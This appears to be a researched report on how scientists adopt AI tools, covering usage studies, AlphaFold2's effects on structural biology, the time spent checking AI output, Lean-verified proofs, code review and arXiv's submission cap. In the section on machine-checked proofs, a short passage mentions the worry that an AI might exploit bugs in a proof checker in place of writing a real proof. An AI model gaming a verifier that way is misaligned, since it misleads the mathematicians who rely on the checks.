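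Scientists used Claude most for data analysis and ChatGPT most for reading and writing. But one study counted sessions and the other counted messages, and they used different categories, so this difference doesn't show that the two companies' users do different kinds of science. For example, if a scientist asks ten short questions about a paper and then requests one long analysis, most of the messages would count as reading.

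OpenAI's researchers did not read the messages, which protects the scientists' privacy but means nobody can check the automatic labels by hand. Xu (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, reports this criticism from outside researchers, along with the objection that everyone in the programme already wanted to use AI. Anthropic's logs likewise include only people who were using Claude. Neither study can therefore measure what share of scientists have adopted AI, however many messages it covers.

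A company that studies its own customers also has a commercial interest in the answer, and it chooses the questions. Anthropic has acknowledged that analyses by AI laboratories "often answer the lab's questions" rather than those of outside researchers, and this spring it let three external institutions design their own studies of Claude data. Some of the published findings are easier to believe because they are unflattering to Anthropic, such as the finding that scientists make little use of Claude for the tasks they consider most important.

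Codreanu and colleagues used Google's records to compare scientists with other workers, which the other two studies can't do. They started with about 15 million Gemini interactions, removed those that were for education or not for work, kept the occupations that do most research, and then filtered again for science. Scientific occupations made up a larger share of Gemini use than of employment. Scientists therefore use AI more than most other workers do, at least among Gemini users.

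Company totals can also give a rough upper limit on how many scientists use a tool. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (January 2026) cited a UNESCO estimate that about 0.1% of the world's population, or around eight million people, are scientists. If all of ChatGPT's 1.3 million weekly users for advanced science and mathematics had been scientists, they would have made up about 16% of the profession. The real share was lower because these users included students and engineers. They sent an average of six to seven messages a week on these subjects. The limit covers only technical use of ChatGPT, since scientists also use other companies' models and many ask ChatGPT for help with things that don't count as advanced science.

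Access is expanding faster than any of these measures of use. By November, OpenAI's academic programme had 20,000 members in 33 countries, according to Zhidongxi, and OpenAI planned to extend free access to more than 200,000 researchers. The share of members still active a year later would be a better sign of routine use than membership numbers.

### Differences between fields

Adoption differs greatly between fields. In the MIT data, 38% of linguistics papers adopted a foundation model in 2024, compared with 19% in computer science and 4.3% in engineering. Adoption had reached 1% in 17 of the 23 fields. Linguistics leads partly because linguists work with text. A paper can belong to more than one field, so some papers may count as both linguistics and computer science.

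AI use varies almost as much among social scientists. In Anthropic's survey, 39% of economists and 25% of political scientists regularly used coding agents, but only 6% of public health researchers and 4% of education researchers did. General AI use varied less. Chatbots can help anyone who writes, while coding agents are useful mainly to people who have data to analyse and are comfortable with a command line. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents each week, more than twice the rate among tenured professors.

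Claude Code is also used disproportionately for computational work. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of Claude Code's research sessions, according to Park. Chemistry and medicine account for a smaller share of Claude sessions than of researchers, which Park links to the time chemists spend in the laboratory and doctors spend with patients.

Yet chemistry was the fastest-growing user of foundation models in the MIT study, among the fields with enough data. Its use of unmodified models grew by 162% a year over three years, about an 18-fold increase, while biology's grew by 107% a year. Models built for biology, not chatbots, were dominant in both fields. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use specialised models about as much as coding assistants. Scientists use language models for coding, writing and general analysis, and specialised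 models for predictions, simulations and new data. Chemists who rarely use Claude may therefore still be early adopters of AI.

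## AlphaFold and cryo-electron microscopy compared

Structural biology allows a closer comparison between software and an instrument than science as a whole does. Two tools have spread through the field in the past fifteen years: the cryo-electron microscope, which costs millions of dollars, and AlphaFold2, a free AI model that Google DeepMind released in July 2021. Researchers deposit the structures they solve in one public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB).

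### Predicting a structure and measuring one

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. An atom-by-atom description of that shape, called the protein's structure, helps biologists work out what the protein does and how a drug might attach to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but measuring the shape requires an experiment. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $100,000 or more per structure and the time at months to years.

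In X-ray crystallography, the most common method of determining a protein's structure, researchers grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and work out the structure from the pattern of scattered rays. Many proteins do not crystallise well, but cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) needs no crystals. Researchers freeze a thin film of protein solution, and the microscope takes pictures of many thousands of single molecules lying at different angles. Software combines the pictures into a three-dimensional map, and a researcher fits the atoms into it.

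AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's structure from the order of its amino acids, without taking any measurements. It compares this sequence with those of related proteins in other organisms. If two amino acids tend to change together across species, they are probably close together in the folded protein, and many such clues narrow down the possible shapes. AlphaFold2 also gives each amino acid in the predicted structure a confidence score from 0 to 100.

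A blind contest has tested predictions of protein structure every two years since 1994. Entrants predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released, and the organisers have long treated a score of 90 out of 100 as equal to an experimental result. Through 2016, the winners' average rarely passed 40. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 reached nearly 90 in 2020.

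The two tools do different jobs, no matter how accurate AlphaFold2's predictions are. A biologist who wants to know a protein's usual shape may need only AlphaFold2, but one who wants to know how that shape changes when a drug binds still needs an experiment.

### Two timelines

The PDB released its first cryo-EM structure in 1991, but the method was little used for two decades because its images were less sharp than those from crystals. Better cameras and image-processing software changed that in the 2010s. The counts below come from *PDB Statistics*, published by RCSB PDB, the archive's US data centre.

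| Year of release | Cryo-EM structures | All structures | Cryo-EM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 57 | 7,742 | 0.7% |
| 2013 | 119 | 9,338 | 1.3% |
| 2015 | 216 | 9,243 | 2.3% |
| 2017 | 563 | 11,061 | 5.1% |
| 2018 | 882 | 11,169 | 7.9% |
| 2019 | 1,451 | 11,479 | 12.6% |
| 2020 | 2,386 | 14,006 | 17.0% |
| 2021 | 2,951 | 12,586 | 23.4% |
| 2022 | 4,104 | 14,290 | 28.7% |
| 2023 | 4,576 | 14,500 | 31.6% |
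| 2024 | 5,791 | 15,469 | 37.4% |

Researchers usually deposit a structure about five months before its release, so counts by deposit date show trends slightly earlier than these counts by release date. Of the 20,974 structures deposited in 2025, 45.3% came from cryo-EM and 53.1% from X-ray crystallography, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*. A separate archive for the three-dimensional maps grew similarly. It took 17 years to reach 10,000 entries, in early 2020, and passed 50,000 in 2025 (EMDataResource, 2025).

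Cryo-EM's share has not levelled off, so its ceiling is uncertain. If the ceiling is 50%, a logistic curve through the 2015 and 2024 figures has a growth rate b of about 0.46 per year, and the share takes about ten years to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, the same rise takes about twelve years. Microarrays took four to five years, judging by citations to the early articles.

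*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) tracked 245,396 PDB entries and 87,656 associated papers, and counted a structure as AlphaFold-related if its paper cited AlphaFold2. By that measure, the AlphaFold-related share of deposited structures rose from zero in early 2021 to 20.5% in 2024. The share was 38.7% for cryo-EM structures and 20.2% for X-ray structures. Those two methods supply nearly all structures, so the overall share should be nearer 27%. The 20.5% figure may be lower because it includes structures that have no published paper yet.

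Sun and colleagues found that uptake of both methods followed an S-curve and had begun to level off. A logistic curve they fitted to the first 18 months predicted the later slowdown. If AlphaFold adoption had reached 90% of its ceiling by the end of 2024, the climb from 10% must have taken less than three and a half years, about a third of the time cryo-EM took.

A fairer starting point for cryo-EM is about 2013, when its share of new structures had just passed 1% and was beginning to climb. It then took about eight years to pass 20%, while AlphaFold2 took about three. Counting from 1991 would make cryo-EM look even slower, but biologists spent most of the next two decades waiting for the images to improve. Structure prediction had a similar wait between the first contest and 2020.

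### What a citation counts

As with other AI models, citations to AlphaFold2 are only a proxy for use. Trišović and colleagues found 2.6 papers citing foundation models for every real adopter. At that ratio, the 20.5% would fall to about 8%.

That correction is probably too large for researchers who solve structures, since they have an obvious use for the model. *AI in Science: Emerging Evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) estimates that about 68% of papers citing AlphaFold2 directly cite it because they used it in their methods. Applying that share gives about 14%. Cryo-EM's figures need no such correction, because nobody can deposit a cryo-EM structure without using a microscope. Cryo-EM took between five and seven years from 2013 to reach 8% to 14% of new structures. AlphaFold2 is still ahead, but by about two to one instead of nearly three to one.

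Neither timeline separates use by new adopters from heavier use by existing ones. The same structure also often appears in both timelines, because researchers who have made a cryo-EM map can fit a predicted structure into it instead of building one from scratch. AlphaFold2 may have spread partly because cryo-EM had spread first.

Delivery as software is only one possible reason for the difference. A crystallography group that takes up cryo-EM has to learn a new way of preparing samples and find time on another machine, but it can add AlphaFold2 to its existing work without giving anything up. DeepMind also ran the model in advance and posted the results, so most users did not need graphics processors or even an installed program.

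### AlphaFold2 and other popular methods

In a report for the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared AlphaFold2 with other prominent advances in structural biology, which they divided into AI methods, protein prediction without AI, and everything else. Nearly 41,000 papers cited AlphaFold2's core papers directly, and about 640,000 more cited them indirectly, through one or more other papers. The number of new papers linked to AlphaFold2 each month was still rising, while the number linked to the other advances had levelled off since 2024.

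Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude that accurate predictive AI tools can spread across science as quickly as high-impact research based on more established approaches. This claim is more modest than the PDB timelines suggest, mainly because of the papers chosen for comparison. Most were among the 0.1% most cited in structural biology, so AlphaFold2 was matching methods that had spread unusually fast. Two of the three groups also consist of prediction methods, which are mostly software. The conclusion is therefore weak evidence about how software compares with instruments, and AlphaFold2 would probably have looked faster next to a typical bench method.

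Indirect citations are a very loose measure of adoption. A medical paper that cites a biochemistry paper that cites AlphaFold2 counts towards the 640,000, even if its authors never looked at a protein structure. Google DeepMind supported the study, though the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods and conclusions.

### Experiments after July 2021

AlphaFold2's release let Hill and Stein study the tool's effects as well as its adoption. In July 2021, DeepMind posted its code and 365,000 predicted structures, including almost all human proteins. It added 560,000 in December and had posted more than 200 million by July 2022. The model's accuracy had surprised most structural biologists, and everyone got access at once, so few researchers could have changed their plans in advance. Economists call such an event a natural experiment because it changes conditions for some cases and not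 others without anyone designing a trial.

Hill and Stein found that researchers deposited experimental structures at about the same rate after AlphaFold's release as before, or perhaps slightly faster. They examined 61,638 structures from 2017 to early 2024, counting a batch of near-identical structures from one team as one and leaving out the virus that causes Covid-19. The rate of deposits should have fallen if predictions were replacing experiments. Researchers were not just finishing old projects, since more than 60% of the structures near the end of the period came from data they had collected after the release. Their papers also kept appearing in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* at about the same rate.

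Across the field, there was little sign that experimenters kept busy by moving to proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly. The average confidence score for the proteins they studied fell by one point, against a standard deviation of more than ten. However, Hill and Stein note that another economist, Qian, found that experimenters did move away from proteins with scores above 90 within narrow classes of protein.

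Habit could explain the steady rate, since structural biologists have spent years learning to solve structures, and those with tenure can carry on whether or not anyone needs the results. But editors at leading journals would presumably lose interest in structures that added nothing to a free prediction. Hill and Stein also cite a comparison of about 100 predictions with experiments, in which about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold2 placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position. In Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight*, Hill adds that experiments have quality problems too, and that researchers have more confidence in a structure when prediction and experiment agree.

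### Predictions as starting models

AlphaFold2 changed how crystallographers work. X-rays scattered from a crystal don't show the structure directly, so researchers usually recover it by molecular replacement, in which they start with the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it until it fits the data. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins should share at least 30% of their amino acid sequence. Before 2021, a researcher with an unusual protein often had no known structure similar enough to start from. An AlphaFold2 prediction can now serve as the starting model.

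Hill and Stein compared how often researchers used molecular replacement before and after the release, according to how similar the protein was to its closest relative in the archive.

| Similarity to the closest solved protein | Use of molecular replacement before July 2021 | Rise afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Just under 50% | 21 percentage points |
| Up to 33% | Over 70% | 12 points |
| Above 33% | About 90% or more | 5 to 7 points |

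The rise was largest for proteins without close relatives, where a prediction added the most. Proteins with close relatives also showed a small increase, so some of the 21 points may have another cause, such as better crystallography software. Researchers who use molecular replacement usually report their starting model, which gives more direct evidence of AlphaFold2's role. By early 2024, AlphaFold2 had supplied over half of the reported starting models for proteins without a sufficiently similar relative, compared with about 10% for the rest.

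These reports measure use better than citations do, because they record the step at which researchers used the prediction. They also show how much the adoption lag depends on which structures are counted. Within three years, AlphaFold2 was being used for half of the crystal structures that needed it most. But over the whole period after its release, it supplied only about 9% of all reported starting models, since most crystallographers already had a good one.

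For crystallographers who had no related structure to start from, this is close to effective use as well as routine use, because it gave them an easier way to solve a structure. Hill and Stein do not measure how many months this saved. The steady rate of deposits suggests that growing crystals, collecting data or finding money still limited how many structures the field could produce.

Sun and colleagues found that structures in papers citing AlphaFold2 agreed less well with their X-ray data. Those data were also less sharp, however, and the difference disappeared among structures with equally sharp data. Researchers seem to have used AlphaFold2 on harder proteins rather than used it carelessly.

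### Research on proteins that had no structure

Most people who use protein structures do not solve the structures themselves. For example, the biochemist Andrea Pauli and her colleagues knew that an egg protein called Bouncer was essential for fertilisation in zebrafish, but not how it recognised sperm. They used AlphaFold2 to predict the structure of another protein, Tmem81, whose role in reproduction was unknown. The prediction led them to propose that three sperm proteins join to recognise Bouncer, and their experiments supported this.

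To see whether such cases were common, Hill and Stein took 546,646 proteins from Swiss-Prot, a database whose curators link each protein to the important papers about it. About 8% already had an experimental structure before the release. These were the comparison group, because a prediction added little to what biologists knew about them. The others gained a structure for the first time. Hill and Stein left out papers that reported new structures, so they measured only other research on the proteins.

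The two groups differed greatly from the start. Solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers each, depending on how one counts papers about several proteins. Hill and Stein therefore compared growth rates rather than numbers of papers:

relative rise = (unsolved papers after / unsolved papers before) / (solved papers after / solved papers before) − 1

Suppose, with invented numbers, that papers on solved proteins went from 100 to 110 a year and papers on unsolved proteins from 10 to 13.2. Papers on unsolved proteins then rose 20% relative to papers on solved ones (1.32/1.10 − 1), although solved proteins gained about three times as many papers. The result would also be 20% if papers on solved proteins fell from 100 to 90 and papers on unsolved ones rose from 10 to 10.8, even though total research would have shrunk. The method can detect a shift in research between the two groups, but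 not whether biologists did more research overall.

Research on previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% on average after the release, relative to research on solved ones, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. Papers on what proteins do increased first, by about 16%. Papers on disease, gene expression, sequences and interactions between proteins increased later but by more, with rises of 60% to 100% in 2024. Research on the visible traits that a protein affects did not change significantly.

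This delay of two or three years makes sense if biologists had to design and run experiments after seeing a prediction. Access took a day, but its effect on published research was still growing three years later.

### How firm the result is

Something other than AlphaFold2 might have drawn attention to unsolved proteins around 2021, so Hill and Stein checked how often papers cited it. By 2024, papers about previously unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold2 about 50% more often than papers about solved ones. But only about 2% of all the protein papers cited it, so either many biologists used its predictions without citing it or AlphaFold2 explains only part of the shift.

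Hill and Stein also compared unsolved proteins just above and below 15 amino acids, the minimum length for inclusion in DeepMind's database. Research on those with predictions grew much faster, but the estimate for 2024 ranged from a twofold to a 200-fold relative increase. This comparison therefore supports the direction of the main result but gives almost no information about its size. When they counted a protein as solved if even a distant relative had a structure, the main estimate fell to between 7% and 17%.

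In their March 2026 draft, Hill and Stein found that attention was already drifting slightly towards unsolved proteins before the release. They adjusted for the drift and still found a significant rise. In the April version, which defines the groups and the baseline year differently, the earlier trend is roughly flat. The direction of the effect therefore seems fairly secure, but exact figures such as 22% depend on choices that reasonable economists could make differently.

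Hill and Stein found no similar shift in drug research. They used ChEMBL, a public database of tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein, and found no significant rise in tests on previously unsolved proteins. The estimate is imprecise, partly because only 1% of the proteins had any test between 2017 and 2024, and drug companies often keep their results private. The study could therefore have missed a modest shift.

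Hill and Stein think the more likely explanation is that companies first need to know what a protein does in a disease, which they can't learn from its structure alone. If so, the growth in basic research may lead to drug research later. They doubt the other explanation, that biologists had already solved the structures of the proteins that matter for drugs, because a US government programme estimates that as many as 4,500 human proteins could be drug targets and approved drugs act on only about 15% of them.

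### Conflicting counts of experiments

Several studies find larger effects on experiments than Hill and Stein do. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson report that researchers who built on AlphaFold2 submitted structures to the PDB at a 45% to 49% higher rate than other structural biologists. These figures cover only users, while Hill and Stein's cover the whole field. If a fifth of structural biologists became 47% more productive and the rest did not change, total output would rise by only about 9%, which could be hard to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation.

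The users might also have produced more anyway. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their previous publications, citations, discipline and location, and compared changes after each one's first citation of AlphaFold2. But scientists often cite a new tool because they have just started a new project, and matching on past work can't account for that. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they can't establish cause, so the 45% to 49% is best read as an upper estimate of AlphaFold2's effect on its users.

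Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins instead of people. Using differences in prediction quality across 530,495 proteins, they found that deposits rose by 41% for proteins that usable predictions covered fully. Such a rise can occur without any increase in total deposits. For example, if researchers deposited 100 structures a year each for well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins, a change to 117 and 83 would be a relative rise of 41%, but the total would still be 200.

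That shift can't be the whole explanation, because one so large should have raised the average confidence score of the proteins in Hill and Stein's data, and the score fell slightly. How each study counts batches of related structures may matter more. Mohnen and Gans found that deposits on previously studied proteins rose by 64%. A team that solves the same protein fifty times, each time with a different molecule attached, can deposit fifty structures, which Hill and Stein would often count as one.

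A similar difference may explain why researchers disagree about how AlphaFold2 changed the direction of research. Mohnen and Gans conclude that it moved experiments towards proteins closer to existing knowledge, while Sun and colleagues conclude that it helped researchers explore. Sun and colleagues called a protein novel if nobody had deposited a similar one more than a year earlier, and they treated everything a team deposited on the same day as one project. The novel share had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but the fall stopped after AlphaFold2's release, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend.

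If one team solves one new protein and another deposits fifty versions of an old one, half of the projects are novel but only 2% of the structures are. Counting projects better shows what scientists choose to study, while counting structures better shows how they use their instruments. Even after accounting for batches, some uncertainty remains, because Sun and colleagues compare with a trend that might have flattened without AlphaFold2. They note that laboratories were reopening after the pandemic at about the same time.

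### Lower-ranked universities

A free database might help scientists who can't afford a microscope. *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) divided 500 universities into four groups, each of which had produced about a quarter of the papers in 17 leading journals between 2013 and 2018. The top group contained 12 universities and the bottom group 364. In structural biology, the bottom group's share of papers rose from just over 24% to nearly 29% within two years of the first AlphaFold's success in 2018, and reached 30% in 2023.

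The timing is a serious problem for this result. Most of the increase came before scientists got AlphaFold2 in July 2021, and few would have trusted the first version in place of an experiment. Divakaruni and colleagues start the "after" period of their statistical analysis in 2019, so their estimates combine the two versions. Cryo-EM's share of new structures also more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, and shared microscope centres could have helped some of the same universities. But such an expensive instrument could just as easily have benefited the richest universities most.

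Their figures for other protein research are more convincing. The bottom group's share did not change after the first AlphaFold, but it rose from 26% to 30% in the two years after AlphaFold2. The share did not shift similarly in less prestigious protein journals or in papers on other subjects in the leading journals. This fits Hill and Stein's finding that AlphaFold2 mattered a great deal to people who use structures but do not solve them.

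*The Impacts of AI at Scale* (Yu, 2026) reports less encouraging results for individual scientists. After AlphaFold2 arrived, structural biologists' paper output did not rise relative to that of other life scientists, but citations to their new projects rose by 10% and their publications in high-impact journals by 4%. Highly cited scientists were twice as likely as less-cited ones to use AlphaFold2 successfully, and the citation gap between the two groups widened. Lead authors on structure papers also became more experienced on average, which suggests the tool did not make it easier for beginners to lead such work.

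Both results could be true, because Divakaruni and colleagues compare universities while Yu compares scientists, and a highly cited scientist may work at a university ranked 200th. If the best-known researcher at each of the 364 universities benefited most, those universities would gain on Harvard while the gap between colleagues widened. Yu's finding may also depend on how one measures it, since Ampudia Vicente and Richardson describe an earlier version of the paper in which AlphaFold2 use was associated with a narrower citation gap.

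The size of a laboratory may also matter. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that laboratories using AlphaFold2 in their methods published 11.5% more papers, compared with 2.5% more for individual researchers who cited it for any reason. The laboratories were harder to match with similar ones, so some of the difference may reflect money and staff they already had. But a group with its own crystals, microscope time and cell biologists can test a prediction soon after downloading it, while a scientist working alone may first have to find a collaborator.

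## The work of checking AI output

A biologist who downloads an AlphaFold2 prediction knows roughly how far to trust it, because the model did well in a blind contest and gives confidence scores with every prediction. She still has to read those scores and decide whether the prediction is reliable for the part of the protein she cares about. Validation therefore takes time both when a field works out how reliable a tool is and whenever someone uses one of its outputs.

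With many instruments, checking each output takes almost no time. A technician calibrates a laboratory balance by putting a certified 100-gram weight on it. If the balance reads 100.00 grams, the whole laboratory can use it for months, because its error at 80 grams will be close to its error at 100.

A general AI model can't be checked against a single standard, as a laboratory balance can be checked against a certified weight. Its errors vary from task to task, so a good result on one task may be weak evidence about the next, and a new version can have different weaknesses. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) describes a test in which three AI tools from mid-2025 searched for literature on eight research projects. The physicists compared the 701 references with lists that experts had made without AI, and looked up every reference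 the experts had not found. Gemini returned the most references (325), but 31% were irrelevant, a higher rate than for either version of ChatGPT. A newer ChatGPT model was available by the time they wrote the paper, so they tested it separately.

### How checking limits the gain

If a researcher can do a task by hand in T hours, the gain in speed from using AI is:

gain = T / (a + k + V/N)

Here a is the time the task takes with AI, k is the time to check the output, V is the time spent validating the tool in advance, and N is the number of tasks before someone has to validate it again.

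Suppose AI cuts a ten-hour task to one hour, but checking the result takes another four hours. The task now takes five hours in total, so the speedup is twofold rather than tenfold.

| Change | Time with AI | Checking time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | 4 hours | 2.0 |
| AI works ten times faster | 6 minutes | 4 hours | 2.4 |
| Checking takes half as long | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3.3 |
| Checking takes a quarter as long | 1 hour | 1 hour | 5.0 |
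| Checking takes six minutes | 1 hour | 6 minutes | 9.1 |

Halving the checking time helps more than making the AI ten times faster. The time spent validating the tool also matters if models change often. A laboratory that spends 40 hours testing each new version and then uses it for 20 tasks adds two hours to each task, which reduces the gain from twofold to 1.4-fold. With 400 tasks, the gain stays close to twofold. Small laboratories therefore benefit most when someone else publishes good tests.

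Researchers can also save time by checking only some outputs. A check that always finds the error is worth doing when p × L is greater than k, where p is the chance of an error, L is the time an undetected error would waste, and k is the time the check takes. With a 5% chance of error, a four-hour check is worthwhile only if researchers would lose more than 80 hours to a mistake. With a 1% chance, the threshold rises to 400 hours. Better models can therefore reduce the time spent on checking as well as on the work itself, but only if users know the error rate.

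AlphaFold2's confidence scores help because they show which predictions need checking. If users of another tool could safely skip checking 80% of its outputs, the average checking time in the example would fall from four hours to 48 minutes, and the gain would rise to 5.6. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes reliable confidence estimates for more open-ended scientific reasoning as an unsolved problem.

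### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians can have a computer do much of the checking. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, they write a proof in enough detail for a small program called the kernel to check every step. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean long. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take 590 days.

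Lean's users certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they confirmed that the hypothesis was correctly stated in Lean, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one checker took just over three minutes on a machine running 64 threads (parallel streams of work), and another took about 28 minutes on 80 threads.

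People still have to check that the Lean statement means what it should. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, but a proof of some other wrong statement could pass every automatic test. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code might assume so.

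The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check because experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Checking a statement is much harder when the library lacks the necessary definitions. A Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions.

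Mathematicians also have to trust the checkers. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers encouraged people to write more independent checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner wrote one that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. This took a lot of work, but the work does not have to be repeated for each new theorem.

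Writing a proof in Lean used to be too slow for most mathematicians, but AI has changed that too. In August, Claude produced a 17-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Anthropic reports that people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can follow to verify their own papers. Mathematicians can therefore use AI for long arguments that they would never have had time to check by hand. They still need time to understand a proof if they want to use its ideas elsewhere, and those ideas are hard to learn from millions of lines of Lean.

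### Software tests and code review

Programmers can automate part of their checking by running code on inputs with known answers. For example, a test of a calendar program might check that it treats 2000 as a leap year but not 1900. Code that passes its tests can still fail on inputs that nobody thought of, so most companies also ask a second programmer to review each change.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling output with AI. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The number of changes per developer that reversed earlier ones rose by a factor of about 1.4, but total output per developer grew faster, so the share of changes that were reversals did not rise.

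Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and roughly doubled after nine months, which illustrates the lag between trying a tool and using it effectively. Part of that doubling reflects company-wide trends. A more cautious estimate by He and colleagues is that using AI raised a developer's output by 46%.

Review changed much more than the reversal rate did. The total number of changes tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half.

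| Share of changes that received | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Because the total number of changes had tripled, people still reviewed more than twice as many as before. They kept up partly by approving more of them without comment.

The stable reversal rate could mean that AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or that much of the human review was never necessary. Some faults may not have been found yet, and reversals don't measure whether code will be hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually good place to use AI, with no limits on spending for the tools. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites StrongDM, which has gone further and forbids human review in its instructions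 to its coding agents.

A scientist who copied that policy would take a bigger risk. When a company's product breaks, customers complain and the company can undo the change, but a wrong number in a paper may go unnoticed for years.

### Data, code and reasoning

In most empirical research, people have to inspect the data, the code and the reasoning, often without knowing what the right answer should look like. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts in which researchers, mostly at American universities, described how they had used AI for one programming task. Of these, 52.8% said they checked the result by running the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person.

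Running AI-written code reveals crashes but not every wrong answer. Weather records often use −999 to mark a missing temperature. If a script treats these markers as real readings and one reading in 500 is missing, the average temperature comes out about two degrees too low. The script runs without an error message, and the average still looks plausible.

Each person described a single task from memory, so some probably left out checks they had made. But O'Brien and colleagues also found no reliable link between how researchers said they had checked the output and how confident they were in their ability to evaluate it. Their confidence depended more on how much they trusted the tool and themselves. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, so the people least able to spot an error may look less hard for one.

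Scientists report spending a lot of time checking AI output. In the Google survey, those who saved time with AI saved almost seven hours a week on average, and Codreanu and colleagues found that they put most of it into more research. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89% of those scientists spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. The survey covered 637 active scientists in the United States and Britain, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). The respondents came from online panels, so the sample may include too many frequent AI users.

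In the ten-hour example, AI saves nine hours before any checking. If a scientist spends a tenth of those nine hours on checking, the gain is 5.3-fold, and if they spend a quarter, it is 3.1-fold. If every task were like this one, the survey's shares would mean that 89% of the scientists who save time gain less than 5.3-fold and 46% gain less than 3.1-fold. The four-hour check takes up 44% of the savings, which is fairly heavy by the survey's standards but not implausible.

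OpenAI surveyed 251 scientists in its free academic programme. Xu reports that about 45% said the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited the value of AI. The others may have used it for work that is easy to check, such as polishing a paragraph, or they may have checked less. Overall, the scientists estimated that ChatGPT let them finish research tasks nearly twice as fast.

An AI-generated idea is harder to check than a script, because often only an experiment can show whether the idea is true. Scientists can still judge whether it is worth testing. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) to rate hypotheses that AI models had generated from the questions in their own papers. The 6,749 who took part rated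 how novel, feasible and likely to be true the hypotheses were, and whether they would adopt them. They spent an average of 15 minutes each, or about 1,700 hours in total.

The experts were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own. They considered these ideas less novel, but more feasible and more likely to be true. The most cited scientists were less willing than others to adopt AI's ideas, even though they did not rate the quality of those ideas any lower. A laboratory that relies on one senior scientist to screen AI's suggestions may therefore reject some for reasons unrelated to their merit.

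### The arXiv submission cap

AI can save an author weeks of work without saving any time for the people who check the paper. Volunteer moderators screen submissions to the preprint archive arXiv, which does not peer-review them. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Annual growth rose from about 10% over the first eight years to about 40% over the last two. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about one for every four or five papers.

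On October 1, arXiv capped the number of papers each person could submit. The rule allows two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time, and rejected papers count towards the total (Avasthi, 2026). Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

Avasthi objects that the cap makes the pace of science depend on moderators' time rather than on how much research people do. A scientist who can finish a sound project every week now has to wait, while someone who submits two poor papers a month is unaffected. But arXiv lacks the moderator time it would need to tell fast scientists from careless ones.

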